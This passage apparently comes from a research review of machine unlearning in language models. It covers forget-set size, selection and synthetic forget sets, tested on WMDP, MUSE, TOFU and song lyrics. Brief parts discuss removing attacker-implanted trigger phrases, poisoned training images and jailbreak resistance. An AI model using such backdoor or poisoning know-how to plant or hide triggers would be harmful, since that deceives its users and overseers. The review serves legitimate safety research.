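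With NPO, the model also forgot about as much biology from 30 documents as from 600, though NPO damaged general knowledge more than RMU in both cases. The model had less cybersecurity knowledge to forget, because it already got 55.5% of the questions wrong before unlearning. RMU again brought its accuracy close to guessing with 30 documents. RMU still did well with six documents, 1% of the set, while NPO needed about 5%.

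NPO's results on cybersecurity vary widely around their five-sample average, with a standard deviation of 4.17. A developer using this method would draw only one sample, and so risks a weaker result than the average suggests. If the results are roughly normally distributed, about one sample in six would give an effectiveness below 63, which is less than 60% of the improvement that the full set produces. RMU's results vary much less on the same task.

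Pal and colleagues found that training a model against 30 documents rather than 600 had no clear advantage in preserving its other abilities, as measured by MMLU. So they also tested addition and subtraction with numbers of two to five digits, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers. RMU preserved these abilities at every sample size. The NPO results varied more, with a possible benefit for arithmetic when the cybersecurity sample was 10%. The small-sample models also resisted jailbreaks about as well as the full-set models, though some relearned faster when fine-tuned on unrelated tasks.

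### Fewer documents, the same amount of training

The small samples save documents but no computation. In the full-set experiment with RMU, the model went through all 600 documents once. With 60 documents it went through them ten times, with 30 documents twenty times and with six documents a hundred times. Each of these comes to 600 presentations:

600 × 1 = 60 × 10 = 30 × 20 = 6 × 100 = 600

NPO training always ran for 140 steps with four documents per step, for a total of 560 documents counting repeats. That is a little less than one pass over the full set, 18.67 passes over 30 documents, or 93.33 passes over six.

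Pal and colleagues say that the effect appears only with enough training. A single pass over 30 documents would give NPO eight steps instead of 140, too few to expect it to work. On WMDP, then, a developer can replace new documents with repetitions of old ones, roughly one for one. The retain set gets the same amount of training in each case, which probably helps explain why a model can be trained on six documents a hundred times each without losing its general abilities.

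The two methods' losses could also explain why their results differ at 1%. RMU uses the same target vector for every forget text, so repeating a document keeps strengthening a change that also suits documents outside the sample. NPO's gradient shrinks once a text has become unlikely. With only six texts, this may happen long before the 140 steps end, and further repetition then does little. Pal and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

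Needing fewer examples helps most when suitable documents are hard to collect. Someone who has to find biology papers on a sensitive subject and have an expert check each one would need to do this for only 30 papers instead of 600. A developer who already has 600 suitable documents would not save any running time by using fewer.

### Does it help to choose the documents carefully?

Researchers have developed many ways to choose a coreset for ordinary training, and Pal and colleagues tried three methods that score the documents. GraNd gives higher scores to documents that produce large gradients during unlearning. Moderate groups the documents into four clusters by their activations and selects those at a middling distance from the centre of their cluster. Min-K% Prob uses the 40% of tokens in each document to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. A document scores highly if even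 these probabilities are fairly high, because the model has then probably memorised the text.

None of the three selection methods reliably beat random sampling. For RMU on biosecurity with 30 documents, the random samples averaged 72.03, and the three methods scored 72.59, 73.78 and 69.48. Pal and colleagues conclude that the gains are marginal and mostly within the variation between random samples. A single good result means little here. With NPO on biosecurity, GraNd was the best of the four approaches at 5%, with 75.19 against 72.47 for random samples, but the worst at 10%, with 71.54 against 74.50. GraNd also makes little sense as a way to save effort, since it needs gradients from ten passes of unlearning on the full set to select a small one.

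Their results include an exception that they don't discuss. With NPO on biosecurity at 5%, the random samples left MMLU accuracy at 54.12, with a standard deviation of 0.56, while the three selection methods left it at 56.55, 56.18 and 55.67. All three are well outside the random range, although each is an average of just two runs. At 10% the advantage was within the noise. So selection may help preserve the model's general abilities even if it does little for forgetting.

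Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) observed in *UPCORE* that unlearning does more damage when the examples in the forget set are spread widely in the model's internal representation. Their selection method, also called UPCORE, therefore removes outliers. It records the activation at the end of each question in the forget set, then repeatedly splits the collection at random values of random features. An example that ends up alone after few splits is unlike the others, and the method drops the 10% that are easiest to isolate. Because UPCORE keeps 90% of the forget set, it isn't a method for unlearning from very little data.

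The test used Llama-3.1-8B and facts with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, grouped into topics. The table shows the results of gradient ascent after ten passes, scored from 0 to 1. "Nearby facts" are related to the forgotten topic but aren't part of it.

| Forget set | Forgotten facts (lower is better) | Nearby facts (higher is better) | Model utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
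| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.820 | 0.433 |
| Complete | 0.018 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Random subset of the same size as UPCORE's | 0.011 | 0.104 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's subset | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

All three sets removed the target answers almost completely, but UPCORE's subset preserved far more general utility than the random one. Even so, the model lost most of the related facts, so the method works poorly for deleting one topic while keeping those close to it.

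Patil and colleagues also tested the facts they had left out of training, all of which the original model answered correctly. After gradient ascent on the remaining 90%, the score on the omitted facts was 0.053 for UPCORE and 0.022 for random omission. With NPO, the scores were 0.231 and 0.206. Forgetting had spread to facts left out of training, whether they were chosen by UPCORE or at random. Another research group found the same effect on WMDP, but this is a much milder test because nine tenths of each topic remained in the forget set. When Patil and colleagues pruned up to half of the examples, the balance between forgetting and utility dipped at 20% and was fairly stable between 30% and 50%.

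A more recent study, *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026), also supports the finding about selection. The researchers hid 100 Harry Potter samples among about 15,000 ordinary instructions, and 200 biosecurity questions among 20,000 medical ones. Starting from 10 or 20 known examples, three search methods had to find the others and supply a forget set. Their success varied widely. On the Harry Potter task with a small Qwen model, one method found less than 16% of the hidden samples, so most of what it supplied had nothing to do with Harry Potter. Yet averaged over both models and both tasks, the quality of forgetting differed by at most 0.012 between search methods, on a scale from 0 to 1. This held for each of four unlearning methods, including NPO and RMU.

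Part of the reason is that every average was at least 0.95, near the top of the scale, so a better forget set could hardly raise the score. When a language model judged the answers instead, it found small but statistically significant differences in how much forgotten information they leaked, and GRACE's selection did worst on that measure. Bushipaka and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the forget set, so their experiment doesn't test the 5% figure. Like UPCORE, GRACE mainly helped to preserve the model's utility. For gradient ascent with a retain loss on a Llama model, utility was 0.46 with GRACE's forget and retain sets, and 0.30 and 0.21 with those from the other two searches.

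### How much of the text is necessary?

If 5% of the documents are enough, most of the words in them may be unnecessary too. Pal and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o1, to pick out every word related to chemistry, biology or disease in their biosecurity samples. They deleted all the other words, kept the rest in order and applied RMU to the resulting lists.

At every sample size, the lists produced most, but not all, of the unlearning that whole documents did. The models trained on the lists also responded to biology text with nonsense, in one case a long string of "were" and "and". Pal and colleagues conclude that a small number of high-impact words may drive the coreset effect, and that the benchmarks or their scoring may be too simple.

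The keyword lists needed 300 passes, though. For a sample of 30 documents, that is 9,000 presentations, compared with 600 for the whole documents, although each list is much shorter than the document it came from. The two runs therefore involved different amounts of training. It would also help to test 300 passes over the discarded words. If training on "however", "associated" and "studies" also made the model fail at biology, the effect would not be specific to the keywords.

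Pal and colleagues offer another explanation for why random samples do so well, which is that a random 5% of the documents contains about 14% of the keywords in the full set, nearly three times its share. But any vocabulary would probably show something similar, because common terms appear in many documents. More importantly, the sample still lacks 86% of the keywords. When a model trained on a seventh of the terms fails across the whole subject, its forgetting must have spread far beyond those terms, and the overlap doesn't explain how.

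A follow-up by some of the same researchers gives a better idea of how much damage a forget set can take. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, degraded the WMDP documents in several ways before unlearning. They masked random words, had a language model paraphrase the text, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. These are the accuracies on the biosecurity questions after RMU, so lower means more forgetting:

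| Forget documents | Accuracy on hazardous questions (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.9 |
| Original text | 32.3 |
| 30% of the words masked | 33.8 |
| Paraphrased | 31.4 |
| Weak watermark | 31.3 |
| Strong watermark | 37.6 |

The strong watermark reduced the documents to broken English, with vague wording and repeated words, but RMU still achieved over 80% of its usual effect. Wang and colleagues also repeated the keyword experiment and found that the important words alone worked about as well as the full text. Their result is a little stronger than Pal's, where the keywords worked somewhat less well than the full text.

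Masking more than about 30% of the words in each document weakened forgetting, even though a developer can discard 95% of the documents. The keyword experiments suggest this is because random masking removes technical words, which those experiments kept while discarding many others. Masking also fills the text with asterisks, and training a model to fail on such text may carry over less well to normal questions.

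To check whether these models had all forgotten the same things, Wang and colleagues compared the questions that each got wrong. The errors after training on degraded text overlapped by more than 93% with the errors after training on clean text. Two models that each got two thirds of the questions wrong at random would already share about two thirds of their errors, and the overlap would also be high if both models had fallen back on the same answer option. But 93% is well above what independent guessing would give, so changing the wording of the documents seems to make little difference to what RMU does.

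### News articles are a harder case

Pal and colleagues describe unlearning with small samples as lossless on both WMDP and MUSE. This is fair for the Harry Potter books. RMU cut verbatim memory (VerbMem) from 99.56 to 5.38 with all the text, and to 4.01 with a random 5%. The small sample also reduced the model's utility less, from 67.01 to 54.62, compared with 40.34 for the full text. NPO cut verbatim memory to zero with the full set, 10% and 5%.

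However, the small samples compare well with a full-set result that is itself a badly damaged model. The retrained reference scores 14.30 on verbatim memory and 74.50 on utility. After NPO with the full set, utility was 31.33, less than half the reference's score. A model unlearned with 5% of the books had a utility of 36.19.

The results on the news articles are evidence against the word "lossless". The next table adds a column for the amount of training, measured in passes over the full forget set, so five passes over a 10% sample count as half a pass. KnowMem measures how well the model can still answer questions about the articles, and PrivLeak should be near zero.

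| Model | Training | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 58.29 | 62.93 | −98.71 | 54.31 |
| Retrained reference | none | 20.75 | 33.32 | 0.00 | 53.79 |
| RMU, all articles | 10 | 21.00 | 54.68 | 1.80 | 44.75 |
| RMU, 10% | 10 | 29.97 ± 2.50 | 18.85 ± 21.99 | −38.87 ± 2.78 | 50.23 ± 1.67 |
| RMU, 5% | 10 | 20.15 ± 7.50 | 12.95 ± 17.17 | −16.42 ± 18.70 | 40.93 ± 4.32 |
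| NPO, all articles | 10 | 0.00 | 47.96 | 107.40 | 37.86 |
| NPO, 10% | 0.5 | 20.54 ± 1.71 | 42.30 ± 1.26 | −99.58 ± 0.14 | 38.54 ± 0.61 |
| NPO, 5% | 0.6 | 7.36 ± 0.79 | 34.28 ± 1.92 | −76.38 ± 7.46 | 32.75 ± 1.75 |

With 10% of the articles, NPO left verbatim memory at 20.54, while the full set reduced it to zero. The 10% result is better because it is closer to the 20.75 scored by a model retrained without the articles. But its privacy leakage was −99.58, about the same as for the untouched model, so an outsider could still tell about as easily as before that the articles had been in the training data. The full set also failed on privacy, but in the opposite direction, with a leakage of 107.40.

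One possible reason is the amount of training, shown in the training column. On WMDP, Pal and colleagues kept the number of presentations the same for every sample size, but for NPO on the news articles they didn't. The full set got ten passes, while the 10% sample got five passes over a tenth of the text, or a twentieth of the training. So we can't tell from this comparison whether the model needed more articles or just more training. Training may be the reason, because the 5% sample got twelve passes and produced more forgetting than the 10% sample from half as many articles. However, the small samples of Harry Potter also got less training with NPO than the full set did (0.7 and 0.4 of a pass against one), and that was enough.

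For RMU, the missing articles do seem to have mattered. With 10% of the articles, verbatim memory was 29.97, compared with 21.00 for the full set, and privacy leakage was −38.87, compared with 1.80. Both differences are several times larger than the variation between samples. Lack of training can't explain them, because RMU had the equivalent of ten passes in every case.

RMU's 5% results are better on average but too unstable to rely on. For KnowMem, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since this score can't be negative, at least one of the five samples must have left it above 28, while the others averaged less than 10. With the three selection methods it was about 50, so whether the model can still answer questions about the news depends on the choice of articles, or perhaps just on chance in training. Selection also made a large difference to NPO at this size. Random samples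 gave a privacy leakage of −76.38, while the three methods gave −1.85, 16.50 and 73.07. The −1.85 is nearly ideal, but two runs per method are too few to credit the method for it.

Pal and colleagues suspect that the coreset effect comes from correlations between the examples in a forget set, and would shrink if the examples were unrelated. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the pattern. Biosecurity papers share a vocabulary, and the Harry Potter books share characters and a style. A report on a football match and one on a court case have much less in common, so forgetting one is less likely to affect the other.

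### When the number and choice of examples matter

Other studies differ on whether more examples help, and much of the difference seems to come from what they try to remove. *DUET* (2026) reports nearly the same results when the forget and retain sets grew from 100 to 200 and 500 samples each. *RapidUn* (2025) instead tests the removal of implanted triggers, phrases that make a model give a response chosen by an attacker. With the retain set fixed at 120 examples, every method tested removed the triggers better as the forget examples increased from 10 to 80. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies cover different ranges and ten examples may be too few for a task where 100 are enough.

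The choice of examples matters more when facts support one another. A model trained to forget where someone was born might still work it out from facts about the person's parents and school. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests a method that adds such supporting facts to the forget set. Both approaches used 236 examples and five passes, so that extra examples couldn't explain any gain. Including supporting facts raised the forgetting score for all five unlearning methods, by 0.033 to 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest gain was for NPO with a retain loss, from 0.716 to 0.883. But in every case the model also lost more knowledge close to the target.

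Personal details are a different problem, because a model can't work out one person's phone number from another's. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used private details from the emails of the energy company Enron and gave the unlearning method only some of them. Forgetting still spread to the others, but their content didn't predict how. The spread was almost unrelated to whether two people had written to each other (a correlation of −0.04). It tended to be stronger between examples that push the model's parameters in similar directions during training (a correlation of 0.73).

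Chen and colleagues used gradient similarity to choose 10% of the examples as a forget set. Later fine-tuning brought back 32.19% of the private details, which they report compares well with using a random 50% of the examples. If so, selection helps far more here than Pal and colleagues found on WMDP. That would make sense, because an arbitrary email address can't stand in for other private details the way almost any biosecurity paper can stand in for the others.

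Thirty documents are enough to unlearn a whole subject only if they are the right sort. Pal's random samples all came from a collection that experts had already put together. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared that collection with cheaper substitutes, using RMU on Llama-3-8B. Before unlearning, the model answered 71.0% of the biosecurity questions correctly.

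| Source of the forget set | Accuracy on hazardous questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Experts' collection | 27.8 |
| Textbook chapters written by a language model | 49.2 |
| Relevant passages filtered from general web text | 56.7 |
| Key facts listed by a language model | 71.2 |

The list of key facts had no effect, although it was about biosecurity. Zhu and colleagues made it by giving a language model the name of the subject and asking for important facts. They call it a keyword-based set, but it is unrelated to the keywords in Pal's experiment. Despite its 20,000 sentences, the textbook set did much worse than the experts' documents. Part of the gap may come from the choice of training settings, which balanced forgetting against damage to other abilities, and with Mistral-7B the textbook set did exactly as well as the experts' documents. But a developer can't assume that any text on the subject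 will work, or that more text will make up for the wrong kind.

The same is true of copyrighted works, whose text is scattered across quotations, reviews and forum posts. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary search engine technique to collect forget sets for songs and books from a large body of training text. Averaged over six models, unlearning with these sets reduced the number of passages the model could reproduce by 21.4% for the works requested for removal and by 23.4% for all the other works.

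## What if only a name or a handful of examples is available?

Real requests seldom come with a large pool of examples like those from which Pal and colleagues drew their random 5%. A music publisher, for instance, may own a song's lyrics without knowing which pages in the training text quote them. A developer in this position can hope that unlearning the known examples makes the model forget the unknown ones too, or can try to produce the missing examples.

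### Does forgetting spread beyond the examples?

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this hope on TOFU's fictitious authors. They taught a seven-billion-parameter Llama model ten facts about each of 20 authors, and everything about the other 180. They then used gradient ascent to make it forget five of the ten facts about each of the 20. In another run, they added five more facts per author to the forget set, none of which the model had learned. This imitates a request from someone who lists every private detail they can think of, without knowing which ones the model has learned.

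The table shows the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers, before unlearning and after 60 steps.

| Facts | Before | Forget set: five known facts per author | Forget set: the same, plus five unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and in the forget set | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but missing from the forget set | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About the other 180 authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

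The missing facts became less likely, but facts about authors the model was not meant to forget fell almost as much. Almost all of the decline therefore came from general damage to the model, rather than from forgetting that spread from some facts about an author to others about the same author.

A short calculation shows when spreading should happen. If a gradient ascent step on a forget set F has learning rate η, the loss on some other set D changes by about

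η × (g_F · g_D)

where g_F and g_D are the gradients of the loss on the two sets. The product is large when the gradients point the same way. Kim and colleagues computed it for the missing facts, subtracted the same product for the unrelated authors, and found that the remainder stayed close to zero at every step. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues found in the Enron emails, where spreading also depended on similar gradients.

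Adding the unknown facts had little effect on the facts that the model was supposed to forget, but it cut the probability of correct answers about unrelated authors from 0.658 to 0.412. Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on text to which the model already assigns low probability, and this includes facts it never learned, even before unlearning begins. NPO doesn't obviously solve this problem, because it compares each probability with the original model's, so both known and unknown facts start at a ratio of 1.

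Forgetting may not even spread between different wordings of the same content. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a data set of question-answer pairs, the targets, each with 50 paraphrases. They trained language models of one to three billion parameters on all of it, applied eight unlearning methods to the target alone, and then asked the paraphrased questions. In all cases but one, the answers were less accurate than before unlearning but still more accurate than before the model had learned the material. The exception was a model that had lost its basic ability to answer. Xu and colleagues call the effect on the paraphrases minimal. Training on the paraphrases also helped the models answer the target question itself after unlearning.

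Arguably, the methods did what they should, since a model retrained without the target but with its 50 paraphrases would also know the answer. Xu and colleagues confirm this for image classifiers. After retraining a classifier without a certain image, they could still reconstruct a similar picture from it, because similar images remained in the training data. They conclude that retraining itself doesn't meet the definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of a sample's influence. It seems more natural to say that the request was incomplete, since anyone who wants a model to forget something wants it to forget all 51 versions. On either view, someone has to find the 50 paraphrases as well as the target.

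In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, the models trained only on the targets and never saw a paraphrase. After unlearning, they still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before learning the targets. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar samples that the methods failed to remove from the training data, but the training data in this experiment had none. More probably, the methods made one wording unlikely but left the content accessible through others.

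These results look very different from those on WMDP, partly because of the material: an invented author's birthplace is unrelated to the prizes that the author won. The method may matter too. Neither of these studies used RMU, which has a single target for all forget text, and this should make it easier for unlearning to spread beyond the examples given.

### When only some of the bad data is known

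Sometimes a developer needs unlearning to spread beyond the examples provided. In 2024, Goel and colleagues introduced the problem of corrective unlearning, which researchers have studied mainly in image classifiers. Suppose someone has tampered with the training images, for example by adding a small mark that makes the classifier choose a wrong label, and the developer has found only some of the altered images. The goal is a model that behaves as if it had never seen any of them. Retraining without the known ones isn't enough, because the rest still teach the model to respond to the mark. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report that existing methods quickly got worse when the developer had identified less than 80% of the bad data.

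Their own method, RELOAD, needed far less. In a test with 100 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it largely corrected the classifier even when given only ten of them. This probably works because the classifier learns the same error from every poisoned image, so ten can stand in for 100. On the related CIFAR-100 collection, an older method did better but required much more computation.

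Newatia and colleagues designed RELOAD for a different case, in which the forget set no longer exists. Companies tend to process deletion requests in batches, and they keep the data in the meantime because the unlearning method needs it. The data could be stolen during those weeks or months. But if a company deletes the data immediately, it can no longer run gradient ascent on it.

The way around this is simple arithmetic. The total loss on the training data is the loss on the forget set plus the loss on everything else, and the same holds for the gradients:

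gradient on the forget set = gradient on all the data − gradient on the retained data

At the end of training, the company saves the gradient on all the data. When a request comes in, it deletes the records, computes the gradient on the remaining data, and subtracts this from the saved gradient to get the forget gradient. It can then take just one gradient ascent step, because the saved gradient is correct only for the model's weights at the end of training. RELOAD makes up for this by resetting some weights to fresh starting values. It picks the weights whose forget gradient is smallest in size relative to their full gradient, on the theory that these already fit the deleted data closely. Finally, it trains the model on the retained data to repair the damage. The saved gradient could leak something about the deleted records. Newatia and colleagues argue that reconstructing them from a single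 gradient summed over all the data is impractical, but they don't prove it.

The results on images are good. After the method unlearned a random 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images, accuracy on those images was within 0.3 percentage points of a retrained model's, while the best of six older methods was 13.1 points away. The results on language models are mixed. When the task was to forget two TOFU authors, forget quality rose from 0.003 to 0.40 and the model's utility improved slightly. When the task was to forget 10 or 20, the model forgot them but lost much of its utility. The researchers suspect that the repair stage had too little data. It had at most 195 retained examples, and the method seems to need at least as many of these as there are prompts about the authors to forget. The two-author task has 40 question-answer pairs and the 10-author task has 200. If the method needs such prompts,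 it isn't entirely free of forget examples on language models.

RELOAD doesn't help someone who has only a name. It works for a company that has all the retained data and saved a gradient during training, but an outsider has neither. Radić and colleagues proved their impossibility results for the reverse case, in which the method has the forget set but none of the retained data.

### Writing a forget set from the name of a subject

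Some researchers have responded to the shortage with algorithms built for small forget sets. Others try to make the missing examples, usually by having a language model write them. This works fairly well for a whole subject. To make their textbook set, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini divide the subject into ten fields. In each field it listed 20 topics for each of four kinds of reader, from primary school pupils to PhD students, and it wrote five short chapters on each topic:

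10 × 20 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 chapters

They split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

This synthetic text worked better than the novels themselves for unlearning Harry Potter. Zhu and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3-8B, which initially scored 75.6% on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter and 75.3% on school mathematics problems. With excerpts from the novels as the forget set, these scores fell to 36.8% and 20.6%. With the textbook set, they fell to 26.2% and 73.3%, so the model forgot more about Harry Potter and kept nearly all of its mathematical ability. This is probably because most of a novel is ordinary narrative English, which the model needs for other tasks, while the textbook sentences contain mostly information specific to Harry Potter.

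Varied text helped in two of the three subjects. When the researchers dropped the topics and then the other steps, GPT-4o-mini's chapters became more repetitive. A combined score for forgetting and preserved ability fell from 17.8 to between 12.7 and 14.2 for biosecurity and from 28.1 to 21.7 for Harry Potter. It hardly changed for cybersecurity.

The size of the collection mattered much less than it seems, because the RMU runs lasted at most 100 steps of four examples each, so none could have used more than 400 of the 20,000 sentences. This fits the low-data results on WMDP, except that a language model wrote these sentences.

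A text generator that isn't the model under treatment may write about things which that model doesn't know, and miss things that it does. BiForget, the method in *From Domains to Instances*, therefore has the target model write its own forget set. The model lists important points in the subject, then writes questions, answers and explanations about them until new text adds almost nothing to the variety of the collection. A further round uses adversarial prompts to bring out material that ordinary prompts miss. The biosecurity set came to 9,196 chunks of 128 tokens, compared with 24,453 for the experts' collection. These are the accuracies after RMU on Llama-3-8B:

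| Source of the forget set | Biosecurity questions (%) | Cybersecurity questions (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| Experts' collection | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| Textbook set | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| The model's own text | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |

The model's own text gave the best result on biosecurity and the weakest of the three on cybersecurity. The researchers attribute the weak result to the model's patchy knowledge of cybersecurity, which made its text a poorer guide to the subject. Before unlearning, it answered fewer than half of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

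Small differences in this table don't mean much. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, unlearning with the textbook set left biosecurity accuracy at 49.2% and MMLU at 59.7%. The later study shown here used the same set, model and method, but the scores were 33.0% and 45.0%. The training settings must have differed, causing more forgetting and more damage in the later study, and this changed the results more than most changes of forget set did.

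For individual facts, BiForget has the model rephrase each question and answer in the forget set. On the TOFU task with two authors, the rephrased versions improved forget quality for all five unlearning methods, with almost no loss of utility. Most gains were small. NPO went from 0.27 to 0.33 and gradient ascent from 0.01 to 0.14, while a method called OBLIVIATE went from 0.08 to 0.92. Like the experiments with 50 paraphrases, these results suggest that a forget set should contain more than one wording. But rephrasing adds no facts, so it can't supply the other half to a person who knows about only half of what the model has memorised.

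### Asking the model about a person

The obvious source of those facts is the model itself. Kim and colleagues propose a procedure, CONFS, that starts with only a name. The developer prompts the model five times to recall all it can about the person, and GPT-4o breaks the answers into single facts. The developer then asks about some of these facts in more detail. If the model has said that the person wrote a certain book, for example, the developer asks when it came out. GPT-4o then turns every fact into a question and answer. Finally, the developer asks the model each question five more times and drops those where it tends to contradict its first answer, since those facts are probably made up. The process takes about four minutes per person.

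TOFU makes it possible to grade the result, because the researchers know all 400 question-answer pairs from which the model learned about the 20 authors. They compared four sets written without access to this data:

| How the set was made | Questions | Real facts found (%) | Questions that match a real fact (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model recalls facts freely | 392 | 17.7 | 9.4 | 0.123 |
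| The RWKU benchmark's procedure | 4,000 | 15.8 | 25.8 | 0.195 |
| CONFS before the last check | 757 | 37.5 | 22.7 | 0.283 |
| CONFS | 300 | 37.8 | 43.0 | 0.402 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, written as a fraction. The 4,000-question set revealed less than half as many real facts as the 300-question set. Many of its questions were about matters such as how an author's style has developed, while CONFS included questions about what the author's father did for a living. A smaller set is not better in itself, since the free-recall set had only 392 questions and performed worst.

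Even the best set seems to miss 62% of the facts, but the grading is strict. A fact counts as covered only if a single question covers everything in the original answer. If the answer gives both a name and a birthplace, for example, two separate questions about them don't count. In more than half of the misses, the set contained some part of the answer.

The quality of the set affected what the model lost. Kim and colleagues measured how much of the true answers the model could still reproduce. This score started at about 0.98 for both the 20 target authors and the others. After gradient ascent with the 4,000 questions, it was 0.59 for the targets and 0.38 for the others, so the model had lost more about the authors it was meant to remember. With CONFS, it was 0.37 for the targets and 0.85 for the others, which is better than the 0.54 and 0.57 left by the 400 real pairs.

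A set of guesses shouldn't beat the real data, and there are reasons to doubt that it did. The sets differ in size, so the runs probably differed in their amount of training. The truth ratio, which the researchers treat as showing more forgetting when it is higher, also favors the real pairs: it was 0.51 for the original model, 0.59 after unlearning with the real pairs and 0.47 after CONFS. The advantage nearly vanished with real people. For the first ten celebrities in RWKU, gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about the target from 0.521 to 0.065 with the benchmark's own forget sets and to 0.060 with CONFS. NPO lowered it to 0.080 with either. The model may be able to produce so much text about celebrities that the way it is prompted matters little. Most people who request erasure are not celebrities, however, so the results for the invented authors may be the better guide for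 them.

CONFS can also miss memorised information. It counts a fact as memorised if the model states it consistently when prompted, so the recall stage would miss a phone number that comes out only when someone types the beginning of a particular email, and the number would be left out of the forget set.

With these reservations, coverage seems to matter more than the number of examples when the target is a person. If forgetting doesn't spread from one fact about someone to the next, each fact needs its own example, and thousands of questions about an author's style can't replace one about the author's father. The developer also can't simply include everything that might be true, because unknown facts did harm in the TOFU experiment. When Kim and colleagues checked the sets they had compared, 54% of the requested facts in CONFS were not among the real ones, and the loss on the retained authors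 rose by 0.11. In the free-recall set, 91% were not among the real ones, and the loss rose by 3.53.

### Facts that give other facts away

A complete forget set may also need to include the facts that imply a target. For example, if Arthur is the father of both Ron and Ginny Weasley, or Molly is the mother of both, then Ron and Ginny are siblings. The method in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* looks for chains of such facts by questioning the model and by decoding names that appear in its middle layers but not in its answers. Another language model checks that each chain implies the target.

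The developer then needs to add only two of the four facts about the parents to the forget set, one about Arthur and one about Molly, because each chain fails if one of its facts is gone. The method chooses them with a minimum cut, a standard calculation on networks that separates two points by removing the set of links with the lowest total weight. Each link is a fact, weighted by the model's confidence in it. If the model is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father and 60% confident that he is Ginny's, the method picks the fact about Ginny.

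For 100 target facts from the Harry Potter books, the forget set for Gemma4-31B grew to 232 examples with the minimum cut and to 639 with every supporting fact. Using NPO with a retain loss, the researchers obtained these scores, from 0 to 1:

| Forget set | Supporting chains weakened | Nearby knowledge unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |
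| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Full coverage destroyed most of what the model knew about the surrounding story. The minimum cut is an incomplete compromise, since the chains kept much of their strength.

The number of examples also mattered here, even for instance-level targets. In the equal-budget comparison on another model, Qwen3.5-27B, the same unlearning method scored 0.716 without the supporting facts and 0.883 with them. With only the 100 targets it scored 0.555, so about half of the total improvement came from having more examples and the extra training that goes with them, and the rest came from the supporting facts. For the other four methods, the share from more examples and training was between a third and three quarters.

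The score also favours the new method, because it measures how far the supporting chains have weakened, and the method trains directly on links in those chains. It does not measure whether the model can still state the target. The method's advantage may also be harder to maintain with more targets. Averaged over the five unlearning methods, the score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suspect that the search missed more of the chains for the added targets.

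### Songs, books and the limits of a better forget set

Song lyrics pose the opposite problem from private facts, because they appear in too many places. Jha and colleagues traced "Never Gonna Give You Up" through a large collection of training text. Exact matches of five words or more covered 94% of the song, and matches of 25 words or more covered 56%. They were spread over at least 147 documents, and elsewhere on the web the researchers found lines from the song in computer code and a restaurant review. Some of the text that helps a model recite a song can even be older than the song. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a collection that predates it, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

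The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. A request names 50 works that a given model can partly recite, and someone has to turn it into a forget set. The test counts passages where the model, given 100 characters, assigns at least 0.1% probability to the exact next 100. It makes the same count for works outside the request, which the model should still be able to continue. It also includes factual questions about the works' contents, which the model should still answer.

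On average, the search-engine forget sets suppressed the other works slightly more than the requested ones, but the results varied widely between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the number of recitable passages fell by 28.9% for the requested works and 51.2% for the others. With OLMo-3-32B, it fell by 43.1% for the requested works and 30.8% for the others. With Qwen3-8B, both reductions were only around 2%.

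Jha and colleagues also tested whether the search was to blame, since it could easily have missed important copies and picked up irrelevant pages. They skipped the search and used the same passages from the requested works for both unlearning and testing. No real developer could choose a forget set that fits the test so well. The models almost completely stopped reciting the requested works, but they also lost a substantial share of the passages from works that nobody had asked them to forget, and some lost general abilities too.

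Forgetting spread from song to song, but it hardly spread at all in the experiments on invented authors. The model produces all the songs by the same kind of recitation, whereas separate facts about a person have no such process in common. With the search-engine sets, accuracy on factual questions about the works fell by only 1.1 percentage points on average, and general abilities by 0.5. The models mostly kept what they knew about the songs but became less able, or less inclined, to recite songs of any kind. If the training reduces recitation in general, a more accurate list of passages won't make the forgetting selective.

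## What do questioning and retraining reveal about unlearned models?

Benchmarks usually ask an unlearned model one plain question at a time. A wrong answer shows that the model didn't express the knowledge that time, but the knowledge may have been either removed or suppressed. To tell these apart without looking inside the network, testers can ask in other ways, or train the model a little more and check whether the knowledge returns.

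### Changing the questions

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft changed the questions about TOFU's invented authors. They taught a three-billion-parameter Llama model about all 200 authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Four of these (NPO, its variants SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU) change the model's weights. The other two, SPUL and ICUL, instead add something to the prompt.

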